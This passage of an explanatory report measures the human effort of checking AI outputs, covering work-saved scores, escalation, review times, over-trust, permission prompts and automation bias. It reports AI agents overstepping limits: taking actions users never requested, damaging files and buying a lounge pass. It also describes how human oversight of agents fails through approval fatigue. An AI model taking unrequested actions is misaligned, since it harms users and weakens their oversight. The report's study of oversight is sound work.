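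Kusa, Lipani and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of work saved over sampling*, describe that score as the most widely used measure for such tools. Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) gives the formula:

**WSS@r = (TN + FN) / N − (1 − r)**

N is the number of records and r is the required recall. TN (true negatives) is the number of irrelevant records left unread, and FN (false negatives) is the number of relevant records the team misses because they are left unread. The first term is the share of all records left unread. The second is the share the team could have left unread by reading in random order, since finding 95% of the relevant records that way means reading about 95% of all records.

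Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant. The team reads 3,000 and finds 190 of the relevant ones, which is 95%. It leaves 7,000 unread, so the score is 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. Compared with reading in random order, the software has saved the team from reading 65% of the records.

Recall is a better quality measure than overall accuracy when relevant records are rare. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, re-examined a test in which one language model scored 96.2% accuracy without finding any of the 172 relevant papers. The clinical audit study has a milder form of this problem, because a system could meet its overall accuracy target while getting most of the rare "medically ambiguous" cases wrong. READY lets an evaluator add a limit on severe failures, but the study's results don't include one.

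The best possible score also depends on how many records are relevant. With 200 relevant records in 10,000, a perfect ranking lets the team stop after 190, for a score of 0.931. With 5,000 relevant records, the team has to read at least 4,750, so the score can't exceed 0.475. This makes averages over several datasets hard to interpret. Kusa and colleagues rescale the score and show that the result equals the true negative rate, the share of irrelevant records that nobody has to read. Fixing recall also fixes the number of relevant records missed, so only the number of true negatives can vary, from zero to the number of irrelevant records. In the example, 6,990 of the 9,800 irrelevant records stay unread, for a rate of 71%.

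The score also gives every missed study the same weight. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) proposes measuring how each study affects the review's outcome, since missing a large trial may matter far more than missing a small one. Madeyski and colleagues looked at 29 papers on screening with language models. Five claimed workload savings, but none of these assigned a penalty to the relevant papers that the model missed. Madeyski and colleagues also recommend counting any record a model fails to classify as needing human review. If evaluators drop such records from the count, as they did in the test with the 96.2% model, a tool can look better because it failed on difficult records.

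In a live review, nobody knows the recall until people have screened everything, as Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out. Reviewers who want to save work have to stop while they are still unsure how much they have missed. The score of 0.65 is the saving a team would get if it knew when it had reached 95% recall.

Researchers now use the measure for language models. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports scores from 46.3% to 89.3% for Gemini 3.0 Flash on five datasets from sepsis guidelines. The model and settings were the same throughout, so a score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses a measure called burden, which is the number of records people label to train the software plus the number it then passes on for reading. Counting the labelled records is useful because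 labelling 2,000 examples uses up much of the reading saved on a search of 10,000 records.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares people and models on 1,131 records, 316 of them eligible. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found between 82.3% and 82.9% of the eligible records and kept between 42.2% and 45.0% of all records for the next stage. A Gemini 3.1 run found 83.9% but kept 56.7%. Its recall was one or two points higher, but people would have at least a quarter more records to read at the next stage. The 95% requirement is also doubtful, because it assumes that people recognise every relevant record they read, and the human workflows here missed more than 17% of the eligible records.

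### Costs, reviewers and correct answers

READY can give each review its own weight, but the clinical audit study weights all reviews equally. On that basis, Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 (111 reviews against 147). If a review took 4 minutes for GPT-5.4 and 5.3 minutes for Sonnet 5, the total work would be about the same. This could happen because a better routing signal means that more of the outputs sent to reviewers are wrong, and wrong outputs may take longer to correct. Review time varies even in abstract screening, a simple task that takes an experienced reviewer 30 seconds on average but several minutes for complex topics, according to *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening*.

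The study also assumes that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right whichever cases they see. In practice, this rate depends on which cases are in the queue. The insurer's reviewers now see 500 claims and get 94% of them right. If they checked all 10,000 claims with the same 80% catch rate, 80 would stay wrong and they would get 99.2% right, because most of the extra drafts were already right.

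When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values for reviewer accuracy, the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 changed a great deal. With perfect reviewers, the two need almost the same amount of review, 25.6% and 27.2%. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, those figures rise to 41.6% and 68.8%, and nine of the 16 systems have to escalate everything. The headline gap of about ten points therefore depends on an assumed reviewer accuracy that nobody tested.

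The study reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify with its chosen threshold. This minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can compare its own reviewers' success rate with these figures.

In the companion paper, when Chatrath and colleagues checked a sample of their reference answers, a clinician's verdict matched the reference in 64 of 70 cases (91%). This seems to offer only limited support for the 90% assumption, because the clinicians had three AI-written reports on each case to help them and the sample was not limited to cases that a system had escalated. The match was lower, at 18 of 24 cases (75%), where the models that produced the reports had split two to one. If escalated cases are mostly of this kind, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

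The analysis also needs a known correct answer for every case. Three AI models supplied most of these, agreeing unanimously on 556 cases and splitting two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems under test, which could favour them on the split cases. Some cases may not have one clear answer, since two clinicians who independently reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of them. The benchmark also deliberately includes many difficult cases, so a hospital shouldn't expect Sonnet 5 to escalate 29.6% of its own cases.

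A hospital that wanted to repeat the test on its own records would first have to pay people to establish the correct answers. Once the agent was in use, nobody would know the correct answers for the cases it released, so the hospital would have to estimate the agent's accuracy on those cases from an audit sample.

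## How long does it take to check an output?

A single review can take a few seconds or most of a morning, so the number of escalations is a poor measure of the work they create. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in a US food-aid programme, varied the time a caseworker spends on each AI flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes. In the scenarios where caseworkers checked only the AI's flags, the cost rose in proportion to that time, although they could correct the same errors.

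### Nearly two hours to review a day's work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives an early measurement of review time for long professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected realistic assignments from 44 occupations and released 220 of them. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to complete one, according to estimates that other experts checked. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. If each of the insurer's 500 escalated claims took 109 minutes to review instead of 4, the insurer would need about 151 reviewers instead of 5.6.

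The 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of how long review takes at work. Software timed experts the first time they graded a task, when they had to read the assignment and its files as well as the drafts. Someone who had set the assignment would probably be faster. But the graders were ranking unlabelled pieces of work, and you can tell which of two reports is better without finding every error in either.

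Patwardhan and colleagues use these timings to estimate how much faster an expert would be with a model's help. The expert reviews every draft and redoes the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

**expected time = drafting time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand**

Here w is the share of drafts that graders preferred to a human expert's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft and had a w of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working alone, although the model drafts 90 times faster than an expert. GPT-4o drafted 327 times faster, but graders preferred only 12.5% of its drafts, so by the same formula an expert using it works at 0.87 times the speed of working alone. An expert who keeps requesting new drafts from GPT-5 until one is good enough needs (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 = 291 minutes on average,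 which is 1.39 times faster than working alone.

A full redo is a pessimistic assumption, since many weak drafts need only a few corrections. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time spent fixing a failed draft from zero to a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speedup with one try between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure is 404 / (4.5 + 109), and a model that never made a mistake would get the same result. Even an instant, perfect draft would give a speedup of only 3.7 if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing it.

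GPT-5's place in this range depends on how bad its failures were. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the losing drafts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If only that 29% needed redoing and the rest could be used as they were, the speedup would be about 2.2. These figures all assume that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

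### Newer timings

Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, which reduces the time the formula allots to redoing work. If w were 75% and the other numbers stayed the same, the speedup would be 1.9. But there's no reason to assume review time would stay at 109 minutes, since cleaner drafts may be quicker to approve, or may have errors that are harder to find.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports newer timings for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used AI spent about 23% less time than experts working alone (1.3 times faster). This time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction, so it measures the whole job better than GDPval's formula does, but it doesn't isolate the review. The AI-assisted work was apparently better too, since the open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. An AI judge made those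 comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 that they also judged.

Zeinali and colleagues also estimate that GLM 5.2 working alone saves 1.64 hours of expert time per task. They subtract the model's running time from the expert's time whenever the model's work is good enough, but they don't include the time a person would need to check whether it is. GDPval's average review lasts 1.82 hours. The two averages weight the tasks differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a review of that length could cancel the whole saving.

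The gap between producing and checking is even wider in accounting. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed accountants four month-end tasks that required finding figures in a company's files. Most of their attempts took 30 to 180 minutes, and their average score was about 37%. Claude Opus 5 finished each of its 20 attempts in under 10 minutes with a perfect score. Barton timed how long the tables took to produce, but not how long Claude's took to check. An accountant who checked them by redoing the work would take much longer than Claude and usually get a worse answer, so a useful check would need a different method, such as tracing each figure to its source file.

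People may still need to check a model's work on other tasks even when it scores perfectly on well-defined ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Checking as a search

Chow's rule treats a review as something with a fixed cost and a fixed catch rate. In practice, reviewers can stop after a minute or keep looking for an hour, and they find more errors the longer they look. Lijo, an independent researcher, models this with a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in V minutes is

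**s = 1 − e^(−V/k)**

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With k at 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each additional minute finds less than the one before.

Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error. Repairing one takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it, and dealing with it later costs c minutes if it escapes. The expected cost of the checking and of any error is

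**V + q × (s × R + (1 − s) × c)**

After V minutes, one more minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about (q/k) × e^(−V/k), and each error found saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

**V = k × ln(q × (c − R) / k)**

The logarithm is zero or negative when q is at or below k/(c − R), which means that even the first minute isn't worth spending. Lijo's example has a k of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 and an escaped-error cost of 600, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to models with different error rates:

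| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors found | Drafts used with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.5% |

The share of drafts used with an error, shown in the last column, stays the same as the model improves from 20% errors to 2%, because the reviewer checks less and finds a smaller share of the errors. A better model saves time but doesn't make the final work more reliable until its error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find does improve reliability. If k fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would halve to about 0.42%, and so would the share of drafts used with an error.

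Review time therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the model. If an escaped error wasted one hour instead of ten, the threshold would be 10%, and a reviewer who spent 12.3 minutes on each draft from the second model would have no reason to check it. An evaluator who publishes minutes per review without reporting how serious the errors were, or how many the reviewers found, leaves out much of what determined the number.

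This simplified model allows one error per draft and assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and decides in advance how long to look. When Lijo tried other relationships between time and detection, the logarithmic formula and the constant escape rate no longer held exactly. If the reviewer stops at the first error, for example, the share of drafts used with an error still in them falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the error rate rises from 2% to 30%.

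### Why over-trust looks faster

Suppose the model makes errors in 10% of drafts, but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. The checking time given by the formula falls from 12.3 minutes to 0.8. The reviewer also finds fewer errors to repair, so the total time saved is 12.3 minutes per draft, which would look like a large productivity gain to anyone timing the work.

The share of drafts used with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. At 600 minutes per error, the additional errors add an average of 45.8 minutes per draft, so the reviewer loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft by over-trusting. A reviewer who made the opposite mistake, believing the error rate was ten times higher than it was, would lose only about 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking.

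The exact losses depend on the exponential formula, but Lijo proves that, however detection improves with time, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more or lets fewer errors through than one who estimates it correctly. A measure based on review minutes alone can therefore reward a developer for overstating a model's reliability, much as an escalation count rewards a model for overstating its confidence.

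### The break-even cost of an escaped error

Whether saved time is worth additional errors depends on what an error costs, which varies from one organisation to another. Lijo proposes reporting the cost at which the answer changes:

**break-even cost = minutes saved per task / additional escaped errors per task**

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. For the over-trusting reviewer, the break-even point is about 160 minutes, well below the 600 minutes it takes to fix an error in the example.

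Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, so using GPT-4 would save time overall only if a wrong answer to a client could be corrected in less than the break-even time of about 47 minutes.

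The consultants may have checked little because they trusted the model too much, or because little depended on the answer in an experiment. Telling some of them the model's true error rate, or raising the stakes, would help separate these explanations.

The break-even cost is a useful addition to a table of review times because evaluators can report it without guessing every reader's costs. But calculating it requires a careful count of the errors that escape with and without AI, and GDPval has no such count for reviewed drafts.

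### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction using copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as reviewers instead of people. Each reviewer received a short brief with nine financial figures on three companies. It could look up lines in the companies' filings one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

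In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained a planted error. Reviewers told the true rate let no errors through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, they made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. They made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews. In Lijo's units, the reviewers saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work, with a break-even point of about 95 minutes.

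Given what they were told, the reviewers mostly chose the option that would take less time on average. A full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it at a 3% error rate would lose an average of only 18 minutes (0.03 × 600). But the stated error rate was wrong, and adding a warning didn't solve the problem. In a third group, Lijo also told the reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of briefs.

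The results only partly support the search model. Reviewers caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so returns did diminish. But when Lijo varied the stated error rate truthfully, 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine, whereas the formula recommends a gradual increase in lookups. Finding every error with nine lookups also departs from the model, because an exponential search never quite reaches 100%.

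A human reviewer has no price list and can get tired or bored, so the 22.5% shouldn't be read as an estimate for people. But the experiment is directly relevant to systems in which one model checks another's work, as long as the instructions state the costs in a similar way.

### People checking AI-drafted text

Some of the best timings of people working with AI drafts come from doctors replying to patients. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among the first doctors to get drafts, and from 21 to 23 seconds in a group that never got them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises the trial's findings as longer reading time, no change in the time spent replying, and longer replies.

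In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used a draft read for a median of 53 seconds before acting, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. They then spent less time writing (74 seconds versus 88), and total times were similar (153 seconds versus 157). Clinicians who started from a draft but discarded most of it had a median total of 171 seconds, although total times did not differ clearly between the groups. This is a smaller version of GDPval's redo problem, because reading a draft takes time even if the clinician then writes their own reply.

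Clinicians' impressions of their workload can differ from the time they spend. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, measured time savings were inconsistent and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, yet many felt less burdened. Editing may be less tiring than writing, which would matter for a definition of reviewer burden that includes attention. But asking reviewers how busy they feel can't replace measuring how long they take.

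Drafts do save time in some settings. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that in an orthopaedic clinic, editing an AI-written visit note took an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for writing one. A doctor who has just seen the patient already knows most of what the note should contain, which probably makes errors easier to spot. The 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) lacked that kind of prior knowledge. They checked claims in data-driven articles, which were not AI drafts, and reached an average of 6 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about 4 minutes each.

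Review times can also vary widely around averages like these. When the doctors in Tai-Seale and colleagues' first group had drafts, a quarter of their reading times were about 14 seconds or less and a quarter were 70 seconds or more. A few long reviews can take up much of the day, so an operator should estimate the total workload by multiplying the number of reviews by the mean time, not the median.

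### What makes checking quicker or slower

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper about research with AI, argues that the time needed to check a claim depends on how new it is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and what happens if the claim is wrong. Length alone is a poor predictor, because a one-line result may require a new experiment to confirm it, while a long table may take minutes to compare with its source.

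Showing reviewers the relevant evidence can reduce the time they spend searching for it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles, with about 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Participants had either the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations made checking faster than the full article. People with the paragraphs judged answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full text may be the better choice for complex answers.

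The explanations in that experiment may have been unusually persuasive, because the prompt told the model to justify the answer whether or not it was right. Still, a product that explains its own answers does something similar. An evaluator who measured only how long checking took would have rated the explanations a success.

The order of the evidence also matters, because good ordering lowers k, in Lijo's terms. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports a user study in which people who saw evidence one sentence at a time, with the most useful first, read an average of 2.48 sentences before deciding. Those who received a selected set read 3.85. The first group also verified more claims successfully (94% compared with 74%).

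Lijo predicts the same benefit from tests and from marking what has changed in a document, but hasn't tried either with people. Automated criticism has so far been only a partial substitute for a human check. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a mathematical project that used GPT-5.4 Pro. Asking models to criticise a proposed proof reduced false claims of correctness but didn't catch every error, and much of the human effort moved from producing arguments to verifying them.

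Sources also help only if reviewers open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of several chatbots rarely looked at the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, whose users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate, which suggests that a plausible answer often discouraged checking.

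A polished image can hide errors, just as polished text can. One task in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was to make a 3D model of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it supplied was untextured and misshapen. A reviewer who looked only at the picture could have approved the work in seconds, because the problem was visible only in the 3D file.

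## How many errors do reviewers catch, and what does load do to that?

The insurer's 80% catch rate is invented, and experiments often find much lower rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. In auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks the commands instead.

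### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the original, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). At the testers' rate, the insurer's reviewers would catch about 20 of the 150 wrong claims in their queue instead of 120.

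Reviewers caught about 17% of errors early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under Chow's rule, adjusted for the errors reviewers miss, an output late in the session therefore has to be 3.4 times as likely to be wrong as an early one to justify a review.

Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people, not within the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position, or how many testers encountered it late. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, part of the decline may be because the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt were more often quick clickers.

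Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer who could lose a production database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. More fundamentally, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous ones. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but only a very large bias could hide a catch rate that an operator could rely on.

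The testers also added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic says most probably are. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they read some requests closely. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, and a rejection may only mean they want a different approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

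Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

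*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. These reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they leave out the damage that reviewers prevented.

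### Vigilance and rare errors

Psychologists call the decline in detection during long, monotonous tasks the vigilance decrement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar problem, approval fatigue, in which users of agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. They add that these users are usually trying to get other work done at the same time. The insurer's reviewers have no other task, so they may stay alert for longer than Anthropic's testers did.

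Expectation, as well as fatigue, could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. In Lijo's search model, the best checking time shrinks as errors become rarer, and eventually reaches zero. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes ten seconds, a developer spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous command. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

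Reviewers did better in an experiment where bad requests were common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and so caught 45%. This fits the rarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different tasks.

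The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When the prompt stated the consequences of approval, volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, less than half the rate with a plain prompt. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a spreadsheet. The plain prompt leaves out the fact that the agent built the spreadsheet from raw invoice data.

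Reviewers with fewer decisions to make don't always catch more errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, leaving people to review ten, including all seven bad ones. This group blocked 53.9%, even though a much higher share of the requests it reviewed were bad.

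Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone, since the first group spent an average of only 142 seconds on them in total. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate to about 68%.

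### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It differs from fatigue because it can affect a reviewer who is fresh and looking carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

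| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. They saw each suggestion alongside the image, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. An insurer could have reviewers decide on a claim before seeing the draft, but it would lose much of the time the draft saves.

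Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received the model's own advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the drop on the three flawed ones was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the drop may have been larger among those who did.

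The trial scored diagnoses, so it doesn't provide a catch rate, but a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues does. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Eighteen messages is a small fraction of a day's work, so fatigue probably explains little of the low catch rate.

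Other professionals have reviewed AI work successfully. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of the medical AI system AMIE, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. It concludes that cardiologists overseeing AMIE mostly caught its hallucinations, and that the two together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The high initial error rate gave reviewers good reason to read closely.

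### When more escalation lets more errors through

If reviewers tire, escalating more outputs can reduce the number of errors they catch. The insurer's reviewers currently catch 120 of the 150 wrong claims among the 500 that the system escalates. If the same people had to check all 10,000 claims, they would see all 400 wrong ones and would need to catch only 30% of them to match their current total. But if their catch rate fell in the same proportion as the testers', which went from 17% to 5%, it would drop from 80% to about 24%, and they would catch 94 errors. Escalating everything would then require twenty times as many reviews and let 26 more errors through.

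Reviewing more claims can lead to fewer errors being caught only if the routing signal is better than chance. Of the 500 claims that the system now escalates, 30% are wrong, compared with 2.6% of the rest, so the extra reviews use up attention on claims that are mostly correct. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong, reviewing more of them would always catch more errors, because even a tired reviewer catches some.

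Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. The test set has 125 possible actions, of which Turan labelled 83 as too risky to run without approval. The simulated reviewer's catch rate depends on n, the number of reviews so far, and on a capacity C:

**catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% after 65, where it stays. A risky action gets through if the system doesn't escalate it or if the reviewer misses it. Turan tried a range of escalation thresholds and found the one that let the fewest risky actions through:

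| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Risky actions missed at the best rate | Risky actions missed at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At full escalation with a capacity of 25, the reviewer handles almost half of the 125 actions at the lowest catch rate. At the best escalation rate, the reviewer handles 80 actions, only about 15 of them at the lowest catch rate. While the catch rate is falling, each extra review lowers it by two percentage points for every later review. If ten risky actions are still to come, that means 0.2 fewer catches on average. At a current catch rate of 80%, escalating another action is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of being risky.

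Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the 42% and 57% follow from that assumption and are not estimates of what real reviewers miss. The curve is probably too generous, because it starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. The test set is also unusual, because two-thirds of its actions are risky. Of the 83 risky actions, 52 only needed a person's approval, so letting one through would not always cause serious harm. The labels are debatable too, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about them.

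Turan acknowledges that the idea of a tiring reviewer comes from earlier work. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system called FALCON to divide cases between an AI classifier and a human expert, taking into account how many cases the expert has already handled. The expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one version, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% early in the session and declines towards 70%. Across several image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant, when both sent the same share of cases to the expert.

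FALCON's experts are simulated too, and they don't recover within a session, so the results don't show how quickly people tire or how much a break would help. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues cite a real example of overload, in which a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical workload is 50. One case can't show how accuracy changes with workload, but an operator could measure this for its own reviewers by recording their catch rate at different points in a shift.

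Escalating very few cases may cause a different problem. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system automates, the more its human operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. Turan's reviewer is perfect on the first case of the day, however long it has been since the last one. An organization that escalated one claim a month could not assume that its staff would do as well.

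### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

In real work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed. *One note in three* (2026) cites a study by a software vendor in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians missed at least 74% of the faulty notes if all of the automated findings were real, but they may have done well if many were false alarms.

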